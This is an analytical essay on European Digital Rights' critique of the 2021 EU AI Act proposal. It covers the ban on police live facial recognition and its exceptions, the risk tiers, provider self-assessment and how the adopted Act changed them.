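# Diego Naranjo and EDRi's critique of the European Commission's April 2021 AI Act proposal

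## Naranjo, EDRi and the proposal they were answering

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published a draft law on artificial intelligence. After many changes, the EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, which numbers its articles differently from the proposal. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, responded to the proposal on the day it came out. EDRi objected that the ban on police facial recognition was too narrow, that most companies selling risky AI would check their own products, and that people harmed by AI would have no way to complain.

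Diego Naranjo was EDRi's Head of Policy at the time. According to a short biography, Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Diego Naranjo*, he had been a lawyer in Spain and had worked at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the EU Fundamental Rights Agency and the Free Software Foundation Europe. He joined EDRi in October 2014 and led its team on data protection, surveillance and copyright. In 2017 and 2018 he sat on a Spanish ministry's expert group on digital rights. He has since moved to the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), which in 2026 published his article *The AI Omnibus*, which criticises the first amendment to the adopted Act.

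### The standard EDRi brought to the proposal

EDRi had settled its position on facial recognition eleven months before the proposal appeared. On 13 May 2020 it published *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (Jakubowska and Naranjo, 2020), with Ella Jakubowska as lead author and Naranjo as co-lead. The paper was partly a reply to the White Paper on AI of February 2020, in which the Commission had suggested treating facial recognition as automatically "high risk", with compulsory checks before use. Jakubowska and Naranjo thought the Commission would have arrived at a ban if it had looked seriously at fundamental rights.

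The paper defined biometric mass surveillance as the untargeted processing of biometric data in places open to the public, whoever does it. Biometric data, in the wording of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), are data about a person's body or behaviour that allow or confirm unique identification, such as facial images or fingerprints. Mass surveillance is any monitoring that does not target a specific individual. The paper counted streets, parks, hospitals, shopping centres, stadiums and online spaces as public. The definition excluded unlocking one's own phone with one's face. By 2021 EDRi was using a slightly wider definition, "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" use, which also covers surveillance aimed at a group without good reason.

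The Commission would later regulate a narrower practice it called remote biometric identification, which meant identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Jakubowska and Naranjo refused to separate identification from detection or from guesses about emotion and behaviour. They wanted a ban based on the effect on people. In their view, mass surveillance does the same damage to rights whether an algorithm or a team of officers watching video carries it out, though AI allows far more of it.

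The legal argument rests on Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which lets a government limit a right only by law, only where the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and never so far as to destroy the right's essence. Jakubowska and Naranjo argued that untargeted biometric processing fails the necessity test because it is never the least intrusive way to reach the aim. Their example is a high school in Marseille where the regional authority wanted facial recognition at the gate. Keeping strangers out was a legitimate aim, but identity badges would achieve it, as the French data protection authority had pointed out, so the system was unnecessary. It was also disproportionate, since it put minors under biometric surveillance just to control entry. The pupils' consent could not justify the system because pupils can't freely refuse the authority that runs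 their school.

In a 2020 Equal Times interview, *The "normalisation of mass surveillance" could pose a threat to social mobilisation*, Naranjo was asked what was wrong with measures that prove useful. He replied that a camera in every home would be very useful against domestic violence, but would plainly be an abuse of power. He also distrusted talk of AI ethics, saying that companies prefer it to talk of rights because people can go to court over their rights, while every company can have its own ethics.

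The argument from essence goes further, because a measure that destroys the essence of a right is unlawful however good its purpose. Jakubowska and Naranjo relied on the 2015 *Schrems* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. They concluded that blanket facial surveillance "undoubtedly" does so too. The analogy is contestable. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, a 2014 case on the storage of everyone's phone and internet records, the court found the essence of privacy intact because the records did not include content. Jakubowska and Naranjo acknowledge this in a footnote, but they never really work out whether a face scanned in the street is more like the content of a message or a record that someone was there. This matters because no exception for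 the police can be lawful if the essence argument holds, whereas if only the proportionality argument holds, a government can at least try to show that some narrow use, such as a search for a kidnapped child, passes the test.

Two further claims in the paper bear on exceptions. Jakubowska and Naranjo denied that a camera system looking for one wanted person is targeted when it runs in a public place, since it has to process every passer-by to find its match. They also argued that cities can later add facial recognition software to cameras installed to deter crime, and Naranjo cited Belgrade, where he said this had already happened. Nor did they think better accuracy would solve the problem, since a system that never errs would be more effective at singling out the groups it watches.

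The paper still accepted targeted biometric identification checks by police under a clear public law. These checks would require individual and reasonable suspicion of a serious crime, a prior assessment of the effects on data protection, independent authorisation, and notice to the people whose data the police had captured, including people who faced no case afterwards.

As evidence of urgency the authors counted at least 15 European countries that had experimented with these technologies in public spaces. The list includes Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so twelve of the fifteen were EU members. It is a count of countries with some known activity, and the reader learns little from it about how many systems were running or how many people they scanned. The authors complained themselves that governments disclosed too little, and the second of their six demands was that member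 states reveal every existing and planned deployment. The others were that:

- member states halt such processing at once;
- they drop planned laws that would permit it;
- the Commission cut off EU funding for it;
- the Commission review existing EU laws on biometrics;
- the Commission bring about an "immediate and indefinite ban", by going to court against member states if necessary.

Naranjo summed up the campaign in EDRi's launch text, which EUbusiness (2020) carried, saying that accepting these systems meant being recorded "as if we were in a perpetual police lineup". He added that mass surveillance was already unlawful under EU law. The paper takes the same position, which shaped how EDRi read what the Commission did next. A partial ban would be progress if the practice were legal, but because EDRi thought it was already illegal, it had to ask whether the ban's exceptions would legalise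 it.

### The letters of early 2021

The campaign turned to the coming AI law on 12 January 2021, when EDRi and its allies wrote to six members of the Commission asking for "red lines", uses of AI that the law would forbid or tightly restrict. EDRi's *Open letter* (2021) made different demands across five areas. The signatories wanted outright bans on biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing (the use of statistical models to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it). They would accept a moratorium on AI at borders until independent experts had assessed the systems. For welfare decisions and for risk scores in criminal courts, they asked for legal limits. The letter carries 62 names, including EDRi's, which matches the statement in EDRi's *Civil society calls for AI red lines* (2021) that it wrote the letter with 61 organisations.

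According to eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire*, 116 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) took up the call in a letter on 8 March. EDRi's *116 MEPs agree* (2021) gives the same number of signatories. EDRi presented the MEPs' letter as support for its own, but the MEPs asked for less. They said the proposal should include "the possibility to ban or prohibit" AI that is incompatible with fundamental rights.

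A third letter went to Didier Reynders, the Commissioner for Justice, on 1 April, and reports differ on how many organisations signed it. ARTICLE 19's *Open letter*, a copy on the free-expression group's website, gives 51. Statewatch's copy, *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), gives 52, the figure readers can check, since it lists that many organisations by name, plus three individuals. EDRi's *European Commission must ban biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021) gives 56. Most likely, groups kept signing after the letter was sent.

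In this letter, the signatories also explained why EDRi wanted a new ban on something already illegal. They argued that authorities and companies exploit gaps in the existing rules. The GDPR prohibits biometric processing in principle but allows it with consent, and operators were claiming consent from people who had merely walked past. The separate EU directive on police data allows it where "strictly necessary", and police forces were applying that test loosely. The signatories gave the example of Italy, where campaigners got a system in Como shut down but the same use then appeared in Turin. Without a specific ban, they argued, private citizens and charities would have to fight each installation after it was running.

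On 13 April the press reported a leaked January draft of the law. EDRi welcomed its list of prohibited practices, but the draft also let public authorities engage in those practices to safeguard "public security". Forty MEPs signed a letter of protest on 15 April, and 35 signed another the next day. The first group objected that public security "is precisely what mass surveillance is being justified with", as quoted in CADE's *Members of European Parliament and civil society groups call on Commission*. The second wanted remote biometric identification in public spaces banned without exception. Some MEPs signed both letters. Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021), from the campaign coalition to which EDRi belongs, counts 61 different people, while EDRi's *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021) gives 62. The campaign's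 figure is better because the campaign explains how the two lists overlap.

EDRi and 14 of its members sent Commission President Ursula von der Leyen a letter with their own comments on the leak. EDRi (2021) warned her that the draft's articles on biometrics could be read as legalising biometric mass surveillance, on conditions that governments would easily meet. This worry followed from the 2020 paper. EDRi also asked for enforcement by the existing data protection authorities, a public database of every AI system used by the public sector, and a right for campaign groups to bring collective complaints. It made the letter public in *Civil society calls for stronger protections for fundamental rights* (2021) on 20 April, one day before the Commission published its proposal.

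### The proposal and EDRi's answer

The proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. It prohibited the highest level, which included systems that manipulate people subliminally, exploit vulnerable groups or score people's social behaviour and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The second level, high-risk systems, consisted mainly of systems with uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, law enforcement and migration. According to ARTICLE 19's *Europe*, these could go on the market subject to mandatory requirements and a conformity assessment, which checks beforehand that the system meets them. The third level carried only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems faced no new obligations.

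The proposal placed most duties on the provider, the company or body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. It placed far fewer on the police force, employer or welfare office that then uses the system on others, which it called the "user" and the adopted Act calls the "deployer". In *EU's AI law needs major changes to prevent discrimination and mass surveillance*, EDRi argued that the people affected by these systems had almost no place in the proposal. It objected to the lack of redress, meaning a way for someone harmed to complain, get a decision and obtain a remedy, and to self-assessment, in which the provider carries out the conformity assessment with no outside body involved. It also complained that the ban on police facial recognition covered only real-time identification, done live or nearly so, and left out post identification, done later on recorded material.

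EDRi did give the Commission some credit, and called the biometric provisions "a small but significant step in the right direction".

The people who spoke for EDRi that April were mostly Naranjo's colleagues. EDRi's press release of 21 April, *EU's AI proposal must go further to prevent surveillance and discrimination* (2021), quotes Sarah Chander, its senior policy lead on AI, and Lotte Houwing of the Dutch member group Bits of Freedom. Chander told reporters that the draft allowed "too wide a scope for self-regulation by companies profiting from AI". Her name is also on the longer analysis, which includes comments from specialists across the network. She also wrote an opinion piece for Euronews, *EU's new artificial intelligence law risks enabling Orwellian surveillance states* (2021), and gave an interview to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center*.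 The subheading of Bloomberg's report on the proposal, Drozdiak's *Facial recognition, other 'risky' AI set for constraints in European Union*, attributes a warning about public security loopholes to EDRi as an organisation.

EDRi issued its critique of the proposal while Naranjo headed its policy work, but neither the press release nor the longer analysis quotes him or bears his signature. His contribution on record came earlier. He co-wrote the paper that set the standard on biometric surveillance, and he defended it in public during 2020.

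## The ban on live facial recognition by police and its exceptions

Article 5 of the proposal prohibited four practices, and live facial recognition by police was the only one with exceptions. It was also the only one where the ban covered use alone. A company could go on selling live face matching, because only a police force that switched it on would break the law. Gross (2021), in *AI Act proposal*, a set of slides that this Commission official presented to national governments, split the ban in Article 5(1)(d) into five conditions, all of which had to hold:

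- the purpose is law enforcement, meaning the prevention, investigation, detection or prosecution of crime, which leaves out national security;
- the system identifies one person out of many, whereas a passport gate only checks that a traveller matches a document;
- it works at a distance, in an uncontrolled environment;
- it works in real time, without "a significant delay";
- the place is a physical space open to the public, whoever owns it.

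The European Commission's text lifted the ban where live identification was "strictly necessary" for one of three objectives. Police could use it to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children. They could use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. They could also use it to look for a suspect if the offence was in one of the 32 categories in the EU's law on the European Arrest Warrant and carried a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned. Because this threshold applied to the maximum sentence, a suspect likely to get a much shorter one could still qualify.

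Even when police were pursuing one of these objectives, Article 5(2) required them to consider how much harm would follow without the system and how its use would affect the rights of everyone concerned. They also had to limit the use in time, place and the people covered. Under Article 5(3), a court or an independent administrative authority had to authorise each use beforehand, based on objective evidence or clear indications that it was necessary and proportionate. In a justified emergency, police could start without authorisation and request it during or after the use, but the article set no deadline for the request.

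Article 5(4) let each member state decide whether to allow the exceptions. A government that wanted them had to pass detailed national rules naming the objectives and offences for which police could seek authorisation. In a country without such rules, the ban applied with no exceptions.

### A suspect at a railway station

In one of Gross's examples of how the conditions work together, police have credible information that a wanted murderer took the train from Madrid to Barcelona, and they want to match the faces of people at the station against the suspect's photograph.

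If Spanish police wanted to use live facial recognition to find a murder suspect in a train station, the proposal's ban would apply. The search is law enforcement, the software identifies the suspect from a distance as passengers walk past, and a station is publicly accessible even if people need a ticket to enter. The police would therefore need an exception. Murder can qualify because it is on the European arrest warrant list and its sentence in Spain is far above the three-year threshold. The police would still need Spanish rules that allow the exception for murder, and a judge who accepts that less intrusive means, such as posting officers at the exits with a photograph, would not be enough. The judge could limit the matching to one station and a few hours. If the train were ten minutes away, the police could start the search and request authorisation later.

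The ban would not apply if police ran facial recognition software over a station's recordings from the day before, because this is "post" identification. They also would not have to ask a judge, since Article 5(3) required that only for live use. They would still have to meet the "strictly necessary" test in the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police. The software would also count as a high-risk system and would have to meet requirements before anyone could sell it.

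The ban would not stop a supermarket in a train station from using live facial recognition to spot known shoplifters, because a private company is not a law enforcement authority unless the state has given it police powers. It looks absurd that, under the proposal, police need a court's permission to look for a murderer while the supermarket can look for a shoplifter without anyone's permission. The GDPR makes this less absurd, since the supermarket would have to fit one of its exceptions for biometric data.

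Under the proposal, police could not use live facial recognition to find someone wanted for an ordinary burglary. The 32 categories of offence include organised or armed robbery but not burglary, so neither a national law nor a judge could authorise the search. The ban would also cover the identification of peaceful protesters. Christakis and Becuywe (2021), in *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, gave this as an example of what the proposal newly ruled out, though they conceded that the Directive's necessity test had arguably ruled it out already.

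### What EDRi welcomed and what it rejected

EDRi welcomed the ban's principle that some uses of AI are unacceptable, as well as the rule that the exceptions have no effect until a country writes them into national law. The Reclaim Your Face coalition was relieved that the Commission had said live identification can "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance". But in the same statement, it accused the Commission of contradicting itself by recognising this harm while permitting other practices that cause it.

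EDRi complained that the exceptions were wide and "ripe for abuse", and that they left people little better off than before. The list of offences supports the first criticism. Alongside murder and terrorism, the arrest-warrant categories include fraud, forgery of documents and trafficking in stolen vehicles, which are very different from the child kidnapping the Commission used to explain the exceptions. The claim that little would change is weaker because, as Christakis and Becuywe pointed out, the proposal would require police to get permission from a judge or independent authority for each live use, which existing EU law did not.

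The report describes a workshop that its writers' university chair organised with Microsoft on 26 April 2021. The participants included five Commission officials, four Microsoft employees and one person from a campaign group, AlgorithmWatch, so the report leans towards the views of people who wrote the rules or sell the technology. However, the Directive supports what the report says about the novelty of authorisation.

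The Commission had considered a stricter procedure. Under the January draft that leaked in April, the authorising body would have had to publish a summary of the planned use for at least 15 working days of public comment and inform the EU's data protection and AI boards. Bracketed text would have let at least one of those boards object within ten working days. According to Christakis and Becuywe, the drafters dropped these requirements as too burdensome and complicated. Police looking for a suspect on a train could not wait 15 days, but the Commission could have kept the wait for planned deployments and exempted emergencies.

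EDRi's second complaint was that the ban did not cover schools, town halls, shops or transport companies, which it called a "missed opportunity". The Commission answered that data protection law already covered them, but that law has had mixed results. In February 2020 a French court ruled against facial recognition at two high schools, for much the same reasons that Jakubowska and Naranjo gave in their Marseille example. In Denmark, the football club Brøndby has used live face matching outside its stadium since July 2019 to pick out banned fans. The data protection authority approved this, with safeguards such as keeping the system off the internet. Gross presented the club as an example of what the ban did not cover. The GDPR therefore sometimes permits the scanning of crowds, which EDRi considers wrong whoever does it.

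I think EDRi's strongest objection was to the omission of post identification. The Commission treated live matching as worse because it has an immediate impact and leaves little opportunity to check or correct a result. That is a reason to regulate live use more tightly, but it does not explain why searches of recordings should need no authorisation. EDRi pointed to Clearview AI, which used photographs from the internet to build a face database for police to search. In a later guide, which Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally* summarised, EDRi argued that retrospective identification can do more harm than live identification. That is plausible, because an archive lets police go back over months of footage and reconstruct who attended which meeting, whereas a live camera only finds people as they pass.

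### Does looking for one person mean scanning everyone?

Jakubowska and Naranjo argued in 2020 that a search for one suspect in a public place is not really targeted. They were right about how the technology works. The software has to find each face in the picture, turn it into a set of measurements and compare these with the suspect's before it can rule anyone out. Even if an operator deletes the non-matches at once, the system has already processed those people's biometric data.

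The number of people scanned cannot by itself determine whether a live facial recognition search is disproportionate. An officer who stands at a barrier with a photograph also looks at everyone, and few people would call that mass surveillance. The comparison is limited, because the officer creates no biometric data and cannot watch forty entrances at once. Duration, place, and what happens to the data also matter, and Article 5(2) required police to take account of these along with the rights of "all persons concerned", including passers-by.

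A better version of the argument came in a June 2021 joint opinion on the proposal from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. EDPB and EDPS (2021) observed that the number of suspects will almost always be "high enough" to justify continuous use. Article 5(3) required a judge to assess each use separately, but nobody had to count the uses. If judges approved two consecutive three-day searches at the same station each week, the cameras would run six days in seven, even though each authorisation was short. A cap on total hours per place could have prevented this, but the proposal had none.

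The two bodies also criticised the distinction between live and post identification. They found it unclear what "a significant delay" meant, and asked why a delay should make a system more acceptable when mass identification can identify thousands of people within hours. They wrote that post identification at a political protest is likely to deter people from assembling, and that private security use threatens the same rights as police use. They concluded that the EU should ban AI that automatically recognises human features, including faces, gait, voice, fingerprints, DNA and keystrokes, in publicly accessible spaces "in any context".

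The opinion did not bind legislators, but it made EDRi's reading of the law harder to dismiss as eccentric, because the regulators who enforce data protection across the EU had reached much the same position on public spaces.

### Why the Commission stopped short of a full ban

Gross described the prohibitions as "deliberately narrow" so that they would be proportionate and not hinder innovation. Gross also described the exceptions to the police ban as narrow. On this view, the proposal already restricted the police as far as was reasonable.

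Some governments would have resisted a stricter ban. France, Finland, Czechia and Denmark told the Commission in 2020 that important public security reasons can justify facial recognition in public spaces under strict conditions, according to European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis*, a shorter version of Christakis and Becuywe's report. Respondents to the Commission's consultation were divided. Of these, 28% supported a general ban, 29.2% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used such systems in public, and 15% would allow them only in certain cases and under certain conditions. The people and organisations who responded chose to take part, so the figures are weak evidence of what Europeans at large thought.

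The ban also raised a constitutional difficulty, because member states had given the EU powers over data protection but kept control of national security and most policing. Christakis and Becuywe thought the Commission was trying to "nationalise" the argument by imposing a ban and letting each member state decide whether to allow the exceptions.

EDRi feared that the exceptions would legalise mass surveillance. Recital 23 of the proposal stated that it was not meant to provide the legal basis for processing personal data, so police could not have relied on Article 5 alone for permission. That permission had to come from "rules of national law", but the proposal never defined the term, and under the Law Enforcement Directive such rules do not have to come from a parliament. Unless its constitution required a statute, a government might have let police use the exceptions by ministerial regulation,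 without parliamentary debate. EDRi overstated what the text itself allowed, but its fear was a reasonable guess about what some governments would do with it.

### From Parliament's vote to the adopted Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live biometric identification in public spaces without exceptions. Its version no longer limited the ban to law enforcement, so it would also have covered private users such as supermarkets. It allowed identification from recorded footage only in a targeted search linked to a serious crime and authorised by a judge. This met most of EDRi's demands.

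During negotiations with the governments, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported that Parliament was seriously considering limited live use of facial recognition in exchange for concessions elsewhere. The December 2023 deal departed from Parliament's June position, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*.

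Article 5(1)(h) of the adopted Act keeps the proposal's structure but changes the details. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the suspect's offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years and appear in the Act's own Annex II, which has 16 categories instead of 32 and omits fraud and forgery. The wording on threats is looser. The proposal referred to an imminent threat, but police may now act on a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack, even if the attack is not imminent.

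The emergency procedure is tighter. Police who start using the system without permission must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results, according to the recital as reproduced by DATUREX (2024), a data protection consultancy. Nobody may use the system's output as the sole basis for a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person.

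Post identification remains legal, but Article 26, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, now regulates it. Police conducting a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or without undue delay. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, such as a shop camera's still of a burglar. The article also forbids untargeted police use with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. However, it is among the rules for high-risk systems, which the AI Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed to 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

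The boundary between live and retrospective use is still vague. The proposal had already tried to prevent evasion of the ban through "minor delays", and the European Commission's *Recital 17* also rules it out, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the test as a question of fact in each case. The adopted Act also leaves private companies outside the ban, so only data protection law governs a supermarket's decision to scan faces. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) argues that the Act failed to ban live systems effectively and still allows broad use. That criticism seems too harsh on the list of offences, which became much shorter, but fair on nearly all the surrounding rules.

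### National cases since the ban took effect

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Its clearest effect so far has been in Czechia, whose government was among those that had defended police use in 2020. Czech police ran live face matching at Prague's main airport and switched it off in August 2025. Czechia had no law allowing police to use the exceptions, and IuRe, a Czech digital rights group, credited the AI Act with the shutdown.

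In September 2025 the Italian data protection authority suspended a service at Milan's Linate airport under the GDPR. The service let passengers board by showing their faces instead of their documents. The authority objected that the airport company stored biometric data centrally, outside the passengers' control. The ban on police use of live facial recognition did not apply, because the company ran the service for travellers who had signed up.

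Hungary tested the Act's distinction between live and post identification. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and extended police facial recognition to petty offences, including attending a banned march. Annex II does not cover such an offence, so live matching would plainly breach the Act. If police photographed the crowd and matched the faces afterwards, the legality depended on how long a delay must be to count as "significant". Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban, and the police then announced that they would not fine participants. By then, neither the AI Act nor data protection law had settled whether such delayed matching was legal.

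## Risk categories and companies assessing themselves

Most of the AI that worried EDRi fell outside the bans in Article 5, so people's protection from it depended on its risk category. The Commission sorted systems in advance by their intended purpose, so a provider could look up that purpose instead of estimating how dangerous its product was. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) classed a system as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needed an outside safety check under other EU laws, or if its purpose appeared in Annex III. That annex covered eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and democratic processes.

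High-risk systems had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for the deployer, human oversight, accuracy and security. Chatbots and deepfakes needed only a notice. The Commission had considered imposing the requirements on all AI, but decided that limiting them to high-risk systems would keep costs down. It could later add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas. In the fuller analysis it submitted that August, *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), EDRi objected that adding a new area would require changing the law itself.

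A high-risk label did not by itself make a use lawful, as Recital 41 stated, and neither did the exceptions to the police ban. Chander wrote that the proposal risked "giving a green light" to discriminatory surveillance by public authorities. That is wrong as a description of the legal effect, but it is more plausible as a prediction, since a police force may well treat a product that has passed an EU procedure as approved.

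### Uses that EDRi wanted banned

The Commission put predictive policing in the high-risk category, along with lie detectors and the profiling of suspects. It acknowledged that police use of AI involves "a significant degree of power imbalance" and that a badly trained or poorly tested system may single people out unjustly. It proposed to address these problems through better data, testing and documentation.

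EDRi thought this remedy would not solve the problem. Crime forecasting models are trained on police records, which partly reflect where officers have patrolled and whom they have stopped. If police respond to a forecast by sending more officers to the same neighbourhoods, they will record more crime there, and the next forecast will seem to confirm the last. Correcting errors in the data does not help when the records accurately describe biased policing. EDRi also argued that scoring people for crimes they have not committed undermines the presumption of innocence. It asked for a ban on all AI that claims to predict future behaviour in policing or criminal justice, including forecasts about places. The argument from biased records is a stronger reason to ban some of these systems than others. A forecast of car thefts based on victims' reports depends much less on where the police patrol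 than a forecast based on drug arrests.

The proposal's high-risk uses in migration included lie detectors, risk assessments of people entering a country or applying for a visa, and tools that help officials examine asylum claims. EDRi wanted to ban AI that assesses eligibility for asylum or a visa, scores applicants on matters unrelated to their claim, or predicts migration in order to stop people from claiming asylum. It pointed out that migrants have weaker procedural protections than citizens, and that governments had already used borders as a testing ground. Chander cited iBorderCtrl, a lie-detection project for travellers on which the EU spent over €4 million between 2016 and 2019.

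EDRi also complained that Article 83 exempted AI in the EU's large migration databases, such as Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. The exemption was narrower than EDRi made it sound, because it covered only systems put into service before the law had applied for a year, and it ended if a change to the database's own legislation significantly altered the AI.

The proposal regulated biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to groups on the basis of their bodies, even more lightly. Deployers only had to tell people they were using it, and police using it to detect or investigate crime were exempt even from that. Software that marked exams counted as high-risk, but software that guessed people's ethnicity from their faces did so only if it served a listed purpose such as recruitment. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, whose comments EDRi included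 in its April analysis, objected that the definition treated hair colour and political orientation as the same sort of category, although nobody can read political orientation from a face. EDRi added that a notice does not help a trans person whom a camera system misgenders in public.

The adopted Act moved closer to EDRi's position on bans. It bans predictions that a person will commit a crime when they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. It also bans biometric categorisation that infers race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, with some exceptions for police. It still does not ban forecasts of where crime will happen or risk scores for migrants.

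### Starting from rights instead of risks

These complaints rested on a general objection to regulating by risk. *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé, 2021) made the case shortly before the proposal appeared. All three writers worked for Access Now, an EDRi member, and their model was the GDPR. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company what data it holds about them, however risky the processing is. Risk affects some of the company's duties, such as what it must do after a data breach, but not whether people have this right. Under a risk-based law, a regulator first decides how dangerous a use is, and uses judged low-risk carry few duties.

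Hidvegi and colleagues expected harmful systems to be classified as low risk, such as automated gender recognition, which many people consider trivial. They also thought that safeguards would be applied to some high-risk uses that no safeguard could make acceptable. They proposed instead that anyone developing or deploying AI, in any field, should have to show through a human rights impact assessment that the system does not violate rights. A risk assessment could then help decide what should follow. Kaminski makes the related point in *The Developing Law of AI* that choosing risk regulation already assumes the technology will be used and needs only minor adjustment. She considers this approach a poor fit for harms to dignity or autonomy.

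The contrast between the two kinds of law is less sharp than the Access Now title suggests. The EU Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business, although Hidvegi and colleagues wrote that human rights cannot be balanced against companies' interests. In 2020, EDRi applied a necessity and proportionality test to facial recognition, and under such a test governments may limit rights. A compulsory assessment for every AI system would also cover spam filters. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) defends risk-based regulation as the right approach to AI. Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that it weakens the AI Act's protection of human rights.

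EDRi criticized the proposal for setting criteria for adding high-risk uses but no criteria or procedure for adding bans, an objection that even someone who accepts regulation by risk can share. If a use listed as high-risk turned out to be intolerable, the Commission could not ban it without new legislation. The adopted Act only partly fixes this, by having the Commission review the list of bans every year.

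### What a provider had to do before selling a system

Suppose a company wanted to sell police forces a program that scores how likely someone is to reoffend. Annex III listed this use, so under the proposal the company would have gone through these steps:

1. It builds the program to meet the high-risk requirements, for example by making sure that the training data are relevant and representative.
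2. It writes technical documentation covering the program's design, data, testing and limitations, and sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for keeping the product up to standard.
3. It checks its own documentation and procedures against the requirements, which the proposal called "internal control".
4. It draws up a declaration that the program conforms, keeps this for ten years and shows it to the authorities if they ask.
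5. It registers the program in an EU database, puts it on the market and monitors how it performs.

Article 43(2) prescribed internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, all except biometrics, so a police force could start using a program that nobody outside the company had examined. The main variation was for banks, whose credit-scoring systems went through banking supervision procedures. A substantial modification required a new assessment, but if a program kept learning after its sale, changes that the company had planned and documented from the start did not count as substantial.

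Article 47 also let authorities allow a system onto the market before its assessment was complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. EDRi feared that authorities could use this to "eradicate" the few existing safeguards. That fear was overstated, because the authority first had to conclude that the system met the requirements, and its permission was temporary.

EDRi initially overestimated the proposal's limits on self-assessment for biometrics. In April 2021 it welcomed rules ensuring that developers could not certify remote biometric identification systems themselves. The Commission had given the same impression in its explanatory memorandum, the introduction to the proposal, which said these systems "would be subject to third party conformity assessment". But Article 43(1) allowed a provider to assess its own system, through internal control, if it had fully applied harmonised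 standards, or common specifications that the Commission could issue in their place. Such a provider could choose instead to go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to check products.

Harmonised standards are detailed technical rules written by European standards organisations such as CEN and CENELEC, and the law presumes that a company following them meets the requirements they cover. A provider had to go to an outside assessor, called a notified body, only if it had not applied the standards in full or if neither standards nor common specifications existed. When the customer was a police or immigration authority, a public supervisory authority replaced the notified body. By August EDRi had noticed the gap and warned that the safeguard "may in practice have no effect". The outside check would have been strongest in the law's first years,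 before the standards were ready, and would have become optional once they were.

### Would outside assessors do better?

EDRi objected to self-assessment because a company has a financial interest in passing its own product. It also doubted that software developers have the expertise to judge effects on people's rights. Karolina Iwańska of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish member group, predicted that self-assessment would be a "superficial 'box ticking' exercise". EDRi also criticised the requirements themselves, writing in its first reaction to the proposal that they relied "naively" on developers to find technical solutions to complex social issues. In August it gave the example of a facial recognition system that meets every technical requirement and still enables mass surveillance once a shopping centre installs it.

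EDRi wanted an independent third party to verify compliance with all the obligations before anyone used a high-risk system. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because providers could choose their notified body and would pay its fees. It would also not prevent harm that comes from where and why a deployer uses a system, such as in a shopping centre. An outside assessor applying the same technical requirements would pass the same system. EDRi recognised this and also asked for human rights impact assessments, which would address its deeper criticism about how systems are used. By August, it wanted deployers to carry them out.

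The European Commission gave several reasons for internal control. It was following EU product safety law, under which manufacturers of many goods check their own compliance, and it wanted to minimise the burden on companies. AI was a young field in which "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated", so notified bodies would need time to build capacity. Authorities would also check systems after sale, using the public database and providers' mandatory reports of serious incidents. More than half of the consultation respondents who expressed a view on enforcement favoured self-assessment combined with later checks, but the Commission noted that this support came especially from business associations.

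The shortage of auditors is the best of these reasons. If the law had immediately required outside checks for every system in Annex III, companies might have waited months for an assessor or got one who knew little about AI. But a shortage justifies only delaying the checks, and doesn't justify a permanent exemption. The Commission partly accepted this, since Article 43(6) let it extend outside assessment to the other seven areas later, after considering how well internal control had worked and whether there were enough notified bodies, though the article set no date for deciding.

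The product safety model supports the Commission's approach less than it seems to. AI in a lift or a medical device was high-risk under the proposal because the product already had to undergo third-party assessment. For Annex III systems, the Commission applied the same "high-risk" label but did not require an outside assessor. Checks after sale also work only if somebody notices the harm. Parents know when a toy injures their child, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked them low because of their ethnicity.

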